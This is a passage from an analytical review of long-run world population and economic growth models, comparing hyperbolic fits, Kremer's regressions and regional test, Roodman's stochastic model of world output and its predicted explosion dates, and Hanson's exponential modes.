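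Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, also find a change at about this time, using growth rates. In hyperbolic growth, the inverse of the growth rate falls in a straight line. They find such a line from about 1680 to 1966, which would reach zero in 2026 if extended. Before 1680, they find periods of steady growth alternating with periods of acceleration. For the earliest millennia, Yakovenko finds nearly steady growth until 3000 BCE, whereas Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find acceleration until 5500 BCE and steady growth for a long time afterwards. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues had to smooth scattered estimates into a series of 206 values before they could calculate growth rates, and with data this poor the smoothing may well affect the result.

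The evidence for hyperbolic growth is strongest for about 1700 to the 1960s. Population rose about fivefold in that period, the later figures are fairly reliable, and two methods give end dates only four years apart. The same hyperbola fits the whole of history less well. With Yakovenko's constants, it gives about 37 million people in 5000 BCE and 22 million in 10,000 BCE, compared with 5 million and 4 million in the standard series. But its figures for 1 CE (130 million), 1000 (255 million) and 1500 (495 million) are all within HYDE's error bands. The case against a single hyperbola therefore depends heavily on guesses about prehistoric population and on the change of slope around 1700.

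Some ecologists still defend one curve for the whole period. Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021), in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, fit an equation of the same form as Yakovenko's, with a single pair of constants, from 10,000 BCE to the 1960s. They plot the growth rate against population, which reveals events hidden in a chart of population, such as the Black Death and the world wars. But all the data from before 1700 fall in the first fifth of the population range, which runs up to 3 billion. The slope of their line mostly reflects the last few centuries, so the fit is a weak test of whether growth followed a different rule earlier.

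The researchers also disagree about when population stopped following the hyperbola. Yakovenko dates the departure to about 2000, when the points rise visibly above his line on a plot of inverse population (1/N), while Lehman and colleagues and Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues put it in the mid-1960s. The inverse scale explains much of the difference. For 1999, when there were 6 billion people, Yakovenko's hyperbola gives about 8.3 billion. This error is nearly 40%, but it takes up less than 3% of the height of a 1/N chart that begins in 1700. His full curve stays close to the data because it includes a term that keeps it from going to infinity, and this term is already large by 1999.

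The year 2030 also depends on that term. Yakovenko notes that hyperbolas ending in 2040 or 2050 fit the data up to 2000 decently, and that he can rule them out only by combining later data with his particular way of bending the curve. He also cites exponents near 1 from Johansen and Sornette as results for world population, but the numbers in their table are for a world stock index.

### What a close fit leaves open

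An analyst who can choose the end date can more easily get a straight line. On a chart with logarithmic scales for both size and time remaining, moving the end date from 2030 to 2050 increases the time remaining for the 1999 point by 65%, from 31 years to 51, but for the year 1 point by only 1%. The analyst can therefore bend the recent end of the line while barely changing the rest. Johansen and Sornette found in their population charts that later end dates improved the fit to recent figures and worsened it for early ones. Analysts can also choose which period to fit. In *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska (2025) complain that the usual practice is to pick an equation and fit it over a "subjectively chosen time domain".

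How well a curve appears to fit also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic chart that covers Roodman's whole output series, a twofold error takes up only about 6% of the height. On an ordinary scale, the largest and latest values dominate the fit. Korotayev and Malkov's preferred curve for output has an R² of 99.86%, but it gives a world output of $4.4 billion in 1 CE. At Maddison's income of $467 per person, that would support fewer than 10 million people. Even if the population was only 170 million, the curve is too low by a factor of about 18, and this error barely lowers the R².

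The stated margins of error are also unreliable, because the usual formulas assume that each deviation from the curve is independent of the others. Deviations in population carry over from one date to the next, since most of the people alive in 1810 were already alive in 1800 or were children of those who were. A plague lowers the figures for generations, so ten successive points below the curve may reflect a single event. Some points aren't separate measurements. Johansen and Sornette remark that population figures for past centuries come from some sort of statistical regression.

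A sound error model would let shocks accumulate from one date to the next, but most of these fits don't have one. Von Foerster and colleagues gave a margin of 5.5 years for the date of the singularity, yet the plain curve that Johansen and Sornette fitted to a similar span of population data reaches its singularity 51 years later. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues warn that when the data stop well short of the singularity, the fitted constants have large errors even if the curve looks good. In *Footprints to singularity*, Bystroff (2021) gave 80% confidence that population would peak between 2018 and 2023 at 7.2 to 7.6 billion, but Yakovenko's data show 8.06 billion in 2023.

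Growth that speeds up only in sudden steps can look like smooth acceleration. For example, an economy following a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date can resemble one that grows exponentially, with its growth rate jumping tenfold 1,000 years before that date and tenfold again 100 years before it.

| Years left | Smooth path: size | Smooth path: growth per year | Stepped path: size | Stepped path: growth per year |
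|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.026% |
| 4,000 | 2.5 | 0.025% | 4.6 | 0.026% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.026%, then 0.26% |
| 400 | 25 | 0.25% | 46 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% | 100 | 0.26%, then 2.6% |
| 40 | 250 | 2.5% | 464 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 2.6% |

On logarithmic scales, the smooth path is a straight line and the stepped path forms three shallow arches above it, none higher than 9% of the chart. With points spaced evenly along the time axis, a straight line explains 99% of the variation in the stepped path. The arches repeat at equal intervals, much like the wave that Johansen and Sornette added to their population curve. Johansen and Sornette report that Hanson plotted world output this way, with an end date of 2050, and got a reasonably straight line with oscillations at the transitions between foraging, farming and industry. In the table, the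 two paths have exactly the same size at four dates, but their growth rates on those dates differ by a factor of 2.6 to 4.

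## Kremer's tests: growth rates against population size, and regions cut off from each other

Kremer compared growth rates directly with population size instead of fitting a curve over time, so he had no freedom to choose the date at which the curve goes to infinity. He also derived the relationship from assumptions about farming and invention before he tested it.

### From inventors to population growth

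Kremer's model begins with an equation for output:

Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A is technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − α is land's share of output. The amount of land doesn't change, so Kremer sets T to 1. Dividing by p gives income per person:

y = A p^(α−1)

Income falls as population grows, because more people share the same land.

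The next assumption is the Malthusian equilibrium. Kremer treats population as adjusting instantly, so income always equals a subsistence level, ȳ. Solving for population gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If land's share is one-third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

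Finally, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Everyone can use each invention, so technology grows at a rate of g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining this with the previous step gives

population growth rate = (g/(1−α)) × p

This is hyperbolic growth, with B = 1. The exact value of B depends on how invention works. Kremer also uses a more general equation, adapted from the economist Charles Jones:

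dA/dt = g p^ψ A^φ

The exponent ψ measures how strongly research output responds to the number of people. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work and above 1 if contact makes them more inventive. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects further progress. The same derivation then gives

B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

The simple model has ψ = 1 and φ = 1. If each inventor instead adds a fixed amount to technology, however advanced it already is, φ is 0 and B falls to about two-thirds, so growth still accelerates.

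The relevant population in the model is everyone who shares ideas, even with long delays, so the model doesn't predict that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Belgium, for example, has few people but uses inventions from all over the world.

Kremer doesn't expect infinite population either. In a fuller version of the model, population takes time to adjust to income. Technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so income rises and the demographic transition begins.

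### The regressions

Kremer calculated 37 growth rates from his population series for 1 million BCE to 1990 and regressed them on the population at the start of each period. The simple model predicts a constant of zero and a positive coefficient on population. If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population, the constant would be positive and the coefficient zero.

| Periods | Weighting | Coefficient (standard error) | Constant |
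|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 | Equal | 0.524 (0.026) | −0.002 |
| 27 since 200 BCE | Equal | 0.537 (0.033) | −0.032 |
| All 37 | Longer periods count more | 0.504 (0.037) | 0.0004 |
| 27 since 200 BCE | Longer periods count more | 0.548 (0.038) | −0.057 |
| 11 of about 200 years each | Equal | 1.11 (0.155) | −0.190 |

In most versions of the regression, each additional billion people is associated with population growth about half a percentage point higher per year. The coefficient doubles when all the periods are about 200 years long. Kremer expected an increase, because population and its growth rate both rise over a long period, but the regression uses only the population at the start.

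Roodman sees a deeper problem with the uneven periods. A plague or a good harvest early in a century changes the population, and so the growth rate, for the rest of that century. So if Kremer's equation, with its simple random error, holds for every five-year period, it can't hold in the same form for every ten-year period. But Kremer applies it to periods of every length.

Kremer got similar coefficients from the population series by Deevey (0.522) and Colin Clark (0.497), and a higher one from John Durand's (0.816), which has only five growth rates. Separate regressions for Europe, China and India from 200 BCE to 1975 also gave positive coefficients.

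He then estimated B from the data. Giving longer periods more weight, he got 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Leaving out the 1970s and 1980s raises the estimate to 1.22, the figure Roodman cites, with a standard error of 0.11. Those decades lower the estimate because population growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1960s to 1.8% in the 1980s, even though the population had grown by almost 50%. The close match with B = 1 therefore depends on data from a time when, according to Kremer, rising incomes were already slowing population growth.

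With equal weights, Kremer's table gives B as 1.43 for the full sample and 0.91 without the last two decades. These two columns appear to be swapped. The constants printed beside 1.43 imply population growth of about 3.8% a year in the 1980s, twice the actual rate, and no least-squares fit that included those years would produce them. Kremer warns that many values of B fit almost equally well.

### Does the fit show more than a rise in growth rates?

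Garfinkel argues that Kremer's main regressions show only that growth rates rose, which was already well known. If population had stayed constant until 1700 and then grown at a steady 2% a year, the same kind of regression would still give a B significantly above zero. A positive estimate from data that include the industrial era is therefore consistent with either continuous acceleration or a single jump in the growth rate.

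Roodman replied in the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that the errors also contain information. Any curve fits any data if the errors can take any form, and he gives the Manhattan skyline as an example. A wrong curve usually leaves a pattern in its errors, such as a long run of figures above the line. In Garfinkel's example, a straight line through the growth rates would be too low just after 1700 and too high later. Kremer looked for such patterns, so Roodman thinks Garfinkel dismissed the regressions too quickly. Garfinkel answered that he had meant only the main regressions, not the tests of their errors.

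Roodman is right that these tests matter, but Kremer's results are mixed. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which is about 2 when successive errors are unrelated, is 1.10 with equal weights and 0.84 when longer periods get more weight. These values correspond to correlations of roughly 0.45 and 0.58 between one error and the next. Kremer suggests that a break around 200 BCE may be responsible. Allowing for breaks then and in 1970 raises the statistic to 1.73, but this means giving up a single rule for the whole period.

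Another test shows that the errors don't drift further and further from zero, as they might if population and its growth rate had merely happened to rise together. The test statistic is −4.25, just past the strictest usual threshold of −4.23. Kremer finds no break in the relationship at 200 BCE or 1970 when he gives longer periods more weight. A test at 1800 finds no break in the full sample but finds one if the data stop in the 1960s. He thinks research productivity may well have risen around the time of the industrial revolution.

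Kremer also argues that random errors in the population figures bias the results against his model. If a historian underestimates the population in one year, growth after that year looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with rapid growth. He finds little sign that the errors are larger for early periods, because growth was so close to zero then that even a large proportional error is tiny in absolute terms. For the same reason, the early periods provide little information about the shape of the relationship. The starting population was below 1 billion in 27 of the 37 periods but reached 4.45 billion in the highest, so the slope depends mostly on the last two centuries.

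To answer the charge that the trend began only with industry, Kremer compares average growth over very long periods. Christiano, in his exchange with Garfinkel, also recommended comparing widely spaced periods instead of running regressions on many short ones. The superexponential equation gives a value of B for each pair of neighbouring periods in Kremer's series:

| Periods compared | Average growth per year | B that fits both |
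|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BCE and 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.0007% and 0.037% | about 2.2 |
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE and 1–1600 | 0.037% and 0.073% | about 0.26 |
| 1–1600 and 1600–1960 | 0.073% and 0.48% | about 1.4 |

Growth speeds up each time, as Kremer says. But around the start of farming the increase is much greater than B = 1 would produce, over the following eleven thousand years it is much smaller, and after 1600 it is greater again. An estimate of B near 1 for the whole series averages very different values, and the figures for the earlier periods are poor.

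Garfinkel's regression on data up to 1700 gives a similar answer for the farming era, with a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one period at a time, he found no B significantly above zero until about 1750. Kremer, however, found a significant effect of population at every date after 4000 BCE in regressions that gave longer periods more weight. Part of the difference probably comes from Kremer's earlier starting date, which brings in the extremely slow growth of the Stone Age. When Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, he also found a positive B for most of the span, but that result depended on the single period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

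### Whether B is 1 or merely positive

These results are strong evidence against B = 1 before the industrial era, but they are compatible with a smaller positive value. Garfinkel accepted Roodman's objection that the important question is whether B is above zero. He had set out to test B = 1 and later revised only parts of the essay to address the broader claim that B is positive, partly because the radiocarbon graphs were too rough to distinguish exponential from superexponential growth unless B was large.

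He then proposed a clearer standard, that the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5 given accurate population data from 5000 BCE to 1700 CE and a plausible treatment of random shocks. This is a reasonable test of whether population size explains the industrial revolution, because a very small B would leave most of the later acceleration unexplained, but it is stricter than necessary for finding out whether growth accelerated at all. Roodman also disagrees that the pre-industrial years are nearly all that matter, since economists first developed the theory behind Kremer's model to explain modern growth.

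Garfinkel also questions the theory itself, because Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data. The exponent φ is one example. Kremer obtained φ = 0.4 by assuming that B was 1 in the past and then matching the model to modern growth of 2% a year in productivity and 1% in population. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) instead compared American productivity growth with research effort and found that new ideas were becoming much harder to find. Roodman converts their estimate to φ = −2.1.

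With ψ = 1 and a land share of one-third, this value gives

B = 1 − (1/3)(3.1) = −0.03

Growth would then be almost exactly exponential. This result is sensitive to land's share, though. If that share is only one-tenth and investment in tools and buildings keeps pace with output, Kremer's formula gives B = 0.69. It is also unclear how well a measure of modern American research applies to farmers in 3000 BCE. A report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) finds that in various growth models, growth would have been superexponential through the twentieth century if population had kept rising with output, even with such steeply diminishing returns to research.

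Garfinkel also suspects that Kremer exaggerates the role of invention. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, drained marshes and terraced hills. New crops could count as technology, but draining a marsh adds farmland, which the model holds fixed.

### Five separated populations

Even a perfect fit to world population couldn't show that more people cause faster invention, because technology might speed up by itself, with each invention making the next one easier and population growing as a result. With ψ = 0, φ = 4 and a land share of one-third, the number of people has no effect on invention, yet B is still 1. Kremer rejects this version because every doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight, and nothing like that happened when technology doubled after the Second World War. He concedes that φ could have been high in the past and fallen since,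 but finds this less plausible.

Separate societies offer a more direct test. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from each other. If all five started with the same technology and population density, the larger regions had more potential inventors, so by 1500 they should have had better technology and denser populations.

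| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Density from Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched in advance) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

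Technology follows the predicted order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while the people of mainland Australia lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. The inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with land area, the chance of the four surviving populations falling into this order would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island lowers it to 1 in 120.

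The predicted densities are less impressive. To match the Old World, Kremer had to make the population effect more than six times as strong as in his main regression. The model is then so close to its singularity that the Old World's population would have become infinite around 1573. It also puts the density of the Americas at less than a sixth of Kremer's figure. Starting with a larger world population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region only partly closes this gap. The model does correctly imply that density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly have changed.

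The odds of 1 in 24 also do little to rule out other explanations, because they are only the odds that a random order would match Kremer's prediction. A larger landmass tends to contain more species, so land area could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference. Jared Diamond stresses in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia had most of the large animals and many of the plants that people could domesticate. The assumption of equal starting densities is doubtful too, since people reached the Americas much later than Africa or Asia.

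Only four of the places still had people in 1500, and the order of the two least populous, Australia and Tasmania, is uncertain. Henry Melville, a newspaper owner in Tasmania, estimated in 1833 that 20,000 people had lived there before Europeans arrived. That would be about ten times the population density of mainland Australia in Kremer's table. Kremer's own figures for the two places overlap, but he argues that more than half of Australia is desert, so Tasmania had fewer people for the quality of its land. Australia also wasn't completely isolated. People brought dingoes there from Asia about 4,000 years ago, according to Prowse (2014), and could have brought ideas with them.

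Kremer relies on Diamond's Discover article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, but its most striking cases, Tasmania and Flinders Island, fit Kremer's equation awkwardly. In the simple model, a small population invents slowly but never loses a technology, yet Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped. Kremer suggests adding a rate at which knowledge decays. With this change, a small population could stagnate or even go extinct.

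The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed a theory of such losses in 2004. In his model, people try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a large group is more likely to produce a better one. Henrich concluded that Tasmania's population had at some point become too small to pass on complex skills. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) gives the island's population as about 4,000 in the eighteenth century.

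Later studies disagree about how general this effect is. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared fishing tools across island societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued that population size doesn't explain past changes in cultural complexity, and questioned the assumptions of models like Henrich's and the evidence from hunter-gatherers. People may also make simpler tools because getting their food doesn't require complex ones.

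Even the favourable studies support only part of Kremer's theory. They link population to the number and complexity of tools at a single point in time, whereas his equation requires technology to improve at a faster percentage rate in a larger society. The islands would show the same pattern, without any acceleration, if a larger population could just keep a larger set of tools in use.

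## Roodman's probabilistic model of world output since 10,000 BCE

Von Foerster, Kremer and most of their successors modeled randomness as errors scattered around a smooth path. Roodman wanted a model in which each shock changes the growth that follows it, and he found the mathematics in finance, where economists use it to price stock options. He wrote the paper in June 2020, with data up to 2019, and posted it to a preprint archive in May 2026.

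Roodman wanted to use the model for an outside view, a forecast based on the statistical record and not the details of the present case, which he could compare with the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century. He also hoped that allowing for chance would make infinite output possible but not inevitable in the model.

### Why uneven gaps cause trouble

The first two figures in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. A little algebra shows why Kremer's equation can't hold in the same form for gaps of different lengths. Take B = 1, and suppose that over five years an economy of size y grows by

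s y + e₁

where s y is the systematic part and e₁ is a random shock. The economy is then 1 + s y + e₁ times as large, so over the next five years it grows by

s y (1 + s y + e₁) + e₂

Adding the two gives the approximate growth over ten years:

2 s y + (s y)² + (1 + s y) e₁ + e₂

The five-year equation, applied directly to a ten-year period, has only a multiple of y and a single shock of fixed typical size. The correct ten-year formula has an extra term for acceleration within the decade, and it gives the shock from the first five years more weight than the shock from the second, by an amount that depends on the size of the economy.

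Over thousands of years these differences become large. An economy that has good luck early on grows faster afterwards, so the range of possible outcomes stretches much further upwards than downwards. A regression with a fixed error misses that long upper tail. Roodman points out that evenly spaced data wouldn't solve the problem, because shocks also build on each other between observations.

### The equation

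Roodman's model is a stochastic differential equation, which applies a growth rule and a random shock at every instant:

dYₜ = (s Yₜ^(1+B) + δ Yₜ) dt + σ √(Yₜ Yₜ^(1+B)) dWₜ

Yₜ is gross world product at time t, in billions of 1990 dollars, and dYₜ is its change over a very short time dt. Dividing dYₜ by Yₜ gives the growth rate, which has three parts.

The first part, s Y^B, is the superexponential term, which Roodman interprets as the reinvestment of output in whatever makes the economy productive. The second part, δ, is a constant rate of growth or decay. It is negative if people, tools and knowledge disappear faster than sources outside the model replace them.

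The third part adds randomness through W, a Wiener process, which moves up or down at random at every instant and whose variance equals the time elapsed. Its typical movement is therefore 1 over one year and 10 over a hundred years. Roodman multiplies these movements by σ Y^(B/2) in the growth rate, so shocks become larger in percentage terms as the economy grows. The same rule holds at every instant, so adding up the instants gives a consistent distribution for a gap of any length.

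Roodman chose the form of the random term because it makes the probabilities computable. Let X = Y^(−B). Without shocks or decay, X falls in a straight line, and Y becomes infinite when X reaches zero. Yakovenko's chart of inverse population is the case B = 1. With Roodman's random term, X follows

dXₜ = (b Xₜ + c) dt + √(2a Xₜ) dWₜ

where a, b and c are constants that depend on s, B, δ and σ. The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951. His solution gives the probability of every value of X at any later date, and therefore of every level of output. Roodman can calculate how probable each observation was, given the one before it, and look for the four parameters that make the whole series most probable. With most other random terms, he would have had to simulate many paths for every set of parameters he tried.

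The drawback is that B now controls both the acceleration of growth and the increase in the size of the shocks. Roodman warns that this restriction may distort the estimated role of chance, and it appears to. Under his preferred estimates, the economy of 10,000 BCE would grow by about 15% in a thousand years, and shocks over that time would typically add or subtract about as much. At the economy's 2019 size, shocks would typically move output by about 10% in a year, but in his data series, annual growth from 1950 to 2019 stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%.

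The model also simplifies by using a single variable. Roodman defends this partly by showing that in models with several inputs, the inputs explode together, and each comes to follow a one-variable equation as the explosion approaches. But the Malthusian equilibrium requires at least two variables, population and technology, so the model can't reproduce the mechanism that kept incomes flat for millennia.

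To compare his method with Kremer's kind of regression, Roodman generated 10,000 artificial histories from his own equation, with B set to 0.552, and sampled each one at the same relative spacing as the real data. His estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. The regression estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were 0.019 too high on average. So the inconsistency in the older method makes its estimates much less precise but introduces little bias. Because the artificial data follow Roodman's equation exactly, the test can't show how either method performs if the equation is wrong.

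### The estimates

Roodman prefers the data from 10,000 BCE to 2019 with one observation per decade after 1950. With those data, he estimates B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05). In simulations that start from the output of 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047 (standard error 8 years). Even though the model allows for chance, the probability that output never becomes infinite is only about 10^−69.

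The standard error measures uncertainty about the median date of explosion, but the date also varies with future shocks. With the parameters fixed at Roodman's estimates, his formulas put 90% of explosions between about 2039 and 2059. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that the same model first reaches 30% annual growth in a median year of 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

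The table gives the results for other data, with standard errors in brackets where Roodman reports them. The alternative versions of the output series use data at ten-year intervals after 1950 unless otherwise marked in the table.

| Data | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |
| Same, annual data after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) |
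| Output from 1 million BCE | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) |
| Same, annual data after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) |
| Preferred, ancient output lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred, ancient output raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's output series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) |
| World output per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 (5) |
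| Output per person in France | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 (43) |

Using annual instead of ten-yearly data after 1950 moves the preferred median by 26 years, more than three times its standard error. Roodman prefers ten-yearly data because annual output may swing around a trend, with fast growth in one year followed by slower growth in the next. His equation has no trend for output to return to, so these reversals look like a sign that a larger economy grows more slowly, and the estimate of B falls. His reason is sensible, but the spacing of the data wouldn't matter if the equation were right, so the 26-year difference is evidence against the equation.

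The results depend less on the ancient figures, at least when all the errors go in the same direction. Roodman gives the oldest observations about a third the weight of modern ones. He also re-estimated the model after changing every figure in proportion to HYDE's error bands. In the lower version, output falls to 37% of the original figure for 10,000 BCE and 47% for 1 CE, while recent figures barely change. In the higher version, those two figures rise by factors of 2.7 and 2.1. The median date moves by only three or four years.

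This check moves all the ancient figures up or down together, which largely preserves their ratios and so the growth rates. It doesn't test the effect of an error at a single date, such as 1 CE, which would be more troublesome.

De Long's series gives an earlier explosion but a similar B. With Roodman's own series ending in 2000, the median explosion year is 2031. Adding the observations for 2010 and 2019 delays it by 16 years.

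For population, B is almost the same as for output but about half of Kremer's 1.03. The explosion comes much later because population growth has slowed so much. With Roodman's estimates, the equation gives population growth of about 1.2% a year in 2019, close to the actual rate, and population then becomes infinite about 150 years later.

The model fits output per person badly. Starting from the level of 10,000 BCE, the median simulated path becomes infinite before 6600 BCE for both the world and France. Roodman also considers the equation unsuitable for these series, because a society can reinvest output in the things that produce it but can't invest output per person in the same way.

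### Tests of fit

Roodman used the preferred version of the model to simulate 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories, and he calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulated histories differ so widely. In a smaller set of twenty, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE in one and is still finite in 5000 CE in others. Roodman also chose the model's parameters to fit the actual series. A path near the middle of the range in one century is likely to be near the middle in the next, so the many observations between the 40th and 60th percentiles are far from independent.

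A stricter test is to check the model one observation at a time. The model uses each observation to give a probability distribution for output at the next, and the actual figure falls at some percentile of that distribution. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with about a fifth of them between 40 and 60, and each should be unrelated to the one before.

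The next table applies this test to the period since 1700, using Roodman's data, formulas and preferred estimates. The percentiles are approximate.

| Period | Growth per year from the equation, at the start | Actual average growth per year | Percentile of output at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 65 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 75 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 99 |
| 1913–1940 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 85 |
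| 1940–1950 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 30 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 95 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 90 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 65 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 45 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 35 |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 35 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% | 20 |

Roodman points out that these percentiles climb through 1820, 1870 and 1913 and fall steadily from 1960 onwards. The equation's growth rate more than triples between 1950 and 2010 because the economy became ten times larger, while actual growth slowed. The model allows for such large random swings that growth of 3.6% a year is only moderately unusual when the equation gives 6%. With smaller shocks, the low percentiles at the end would be even lower.

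A formal test shows no clear sign that the percentiles are unevenly spread (p = 0.49), though Roodman cautions that the sample may be too small to reveal one. The model fails a test for correlation between successive percentiles (p = 0.007). With annual data after 1950, it fails both tests.

Correlated percentiles contradict the model's assumption that the economy's current size contains everything relevant to its future growth. A shock can permanently raise output, but the next prediction starts from that higher output, so it already accounts for the shock. Another large error in the same direction should then be no more likely than usual. Several in a row suggest that something other than size was keeping growth high, such as new institutions or a cluster of related inventions. Something other than size also slowed growth after 1960.

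These percentiles also involve hindsight, because Roodman estimated the parameters from data that include the industrial revolution. In a second version, he predicted each observation from 1600 to 2019 using only earlier data. For 1820, he fitted the model to the figures up to 1700 and simulated many paths over the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though he based those predictions on data that included the preceding rapid growth. The four figures from 1990 onwards were all at low percentiles.

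A correct model would produce three observations in a row above the 90th percentile, out of 14, only about 1% of the time. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest. Davidson treats the misfit around the industrial revolution as evidence that growth jumped to a new level, though he still thinks the feedback between people and ideas was important. He attributes the misfit since 1960 to the demographic transition.

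### What the model rules out

Roodman formally tests his model against one alternative, in which s is zero and the average growth rate is the same whatever the size of the economy. The data reject this alternative overwhelmingly. But people who doubt smooth acceleration don't believe the average rate stayed the same from 10,000 BCE to 2019 either. Garfinkel and others propose growth in steps, which Roodman's paper doesn't test, so rejecting constant growth doesn't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps.

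The 10^−69 probability is roughly the chance that a run of negative random shocks shrinks the world economy about a millionfold. In this model, output can avoid reaching infinity only by shrinking towards zero, and decay outweighs systematic growth only when world output is below about $69 million, which at $400 per person is enough for some 170,000 people. The probability doesn't include a future in which growth settles at 2% a year or output levels off, because the equation allows neither.

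Even within the model, the data hardly determine this number. It ranges from about 10^−43 to 10^−153 across the four versions of the output series that Roodman fits up to 2019. It also depends on the decay rate δ. Explosion would be certain if δ were zero, and Roodman's estimate of −0.003% a year has a standard error about four times as large.

The simulations allow for random shocks and imprecise parameter estimates but, as Roodman acknowledges in a footnote, not for uncertainty about the model's structure. The chance that the structure is wrong is vastly larger than 10^−69. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the rule had stopped working, and that growth would then stay moderate, would put the chance of no explosion at about 10%.

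### A million years of data

Roodman also fitted the model to data from 1 million BCE, using Deevey's early population estimates. World output in that series starts at $50 million. When fitted with annual data after 1950, the model gives a 98% chance that an economy starting at that size never takes off. Output escapes decay in only one of 99 simulated histories, where it becomes infinite within a quarter of a million years.

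This result comes from the small starting size. In this version, systematic growth outweighs decay only when output is above about $77 million. Humanity starts below that threshold and needs a long run of good luck to cross it. With the same parameters, an economy that has reached the $1.6 billion of 10,000 BCE is almost certain to explode. The 98% is therefore the chance that humanity remains a small population of foragers, and it depends on the least reliable figures in the series. Using data at ten-year intervals after 1950 lowers the threshold to $45 million, just below the starting point, and the probability to 61%, with a standard error of 51 percentage points.

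Roodman offers two explanations for the conflict between the 98% figure and what actually happened. One is that the model is roughly right and humanity was lucky. Only a species that took off could produce economists to calculate the odds, so their existence is little evidence of how likely the takeoff was. The other is that the model leaves out too much. It has no Malthusian equilibrium to steady small populations, so they drift towards extinction far too easily. It also applies the same parameters before and after the development of language, which made it much easier for people to share ideas. Roodman prefers the version that starts in 10,000 BCE partly for this reason.

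## Rival descriptions: separate growth phases or a single transition

Roodman's model applies one rule to twelve thousand years, and it fits worst around the industrial revolution. Other researchers let the rule change. Some think the economy has passed through several phases of steady growth, each far faster than the last. Others think the pattern of growth changed only once in recent history, when Britain industrialised.

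### Hanson's exponential modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats world output as the sum of several economies that grow side by side, each at a constant rate:

output = c₁ 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ 2^(t/D₂) + c₃ 2^(t/D₃) + c₄ 2^(t/D₄)

Each term has a size c and a doubling time D, so four terms need eight constants. The slowest-growing term is the largest at first. The faster ones start out tiny and overtake it one after another, so total growth speeds up only around the times when one term overtakes another.

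Hanson fitted this model to 54 estimates of output since 2 million BCE, mostly from De Long's preferred series, which includes the fourfold adjustment for new goods. Three terms fit visibly worse than four. But the fourth term, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no obvious period of history, and Hanson thinks it only makes the change from farming to industry more gradual.

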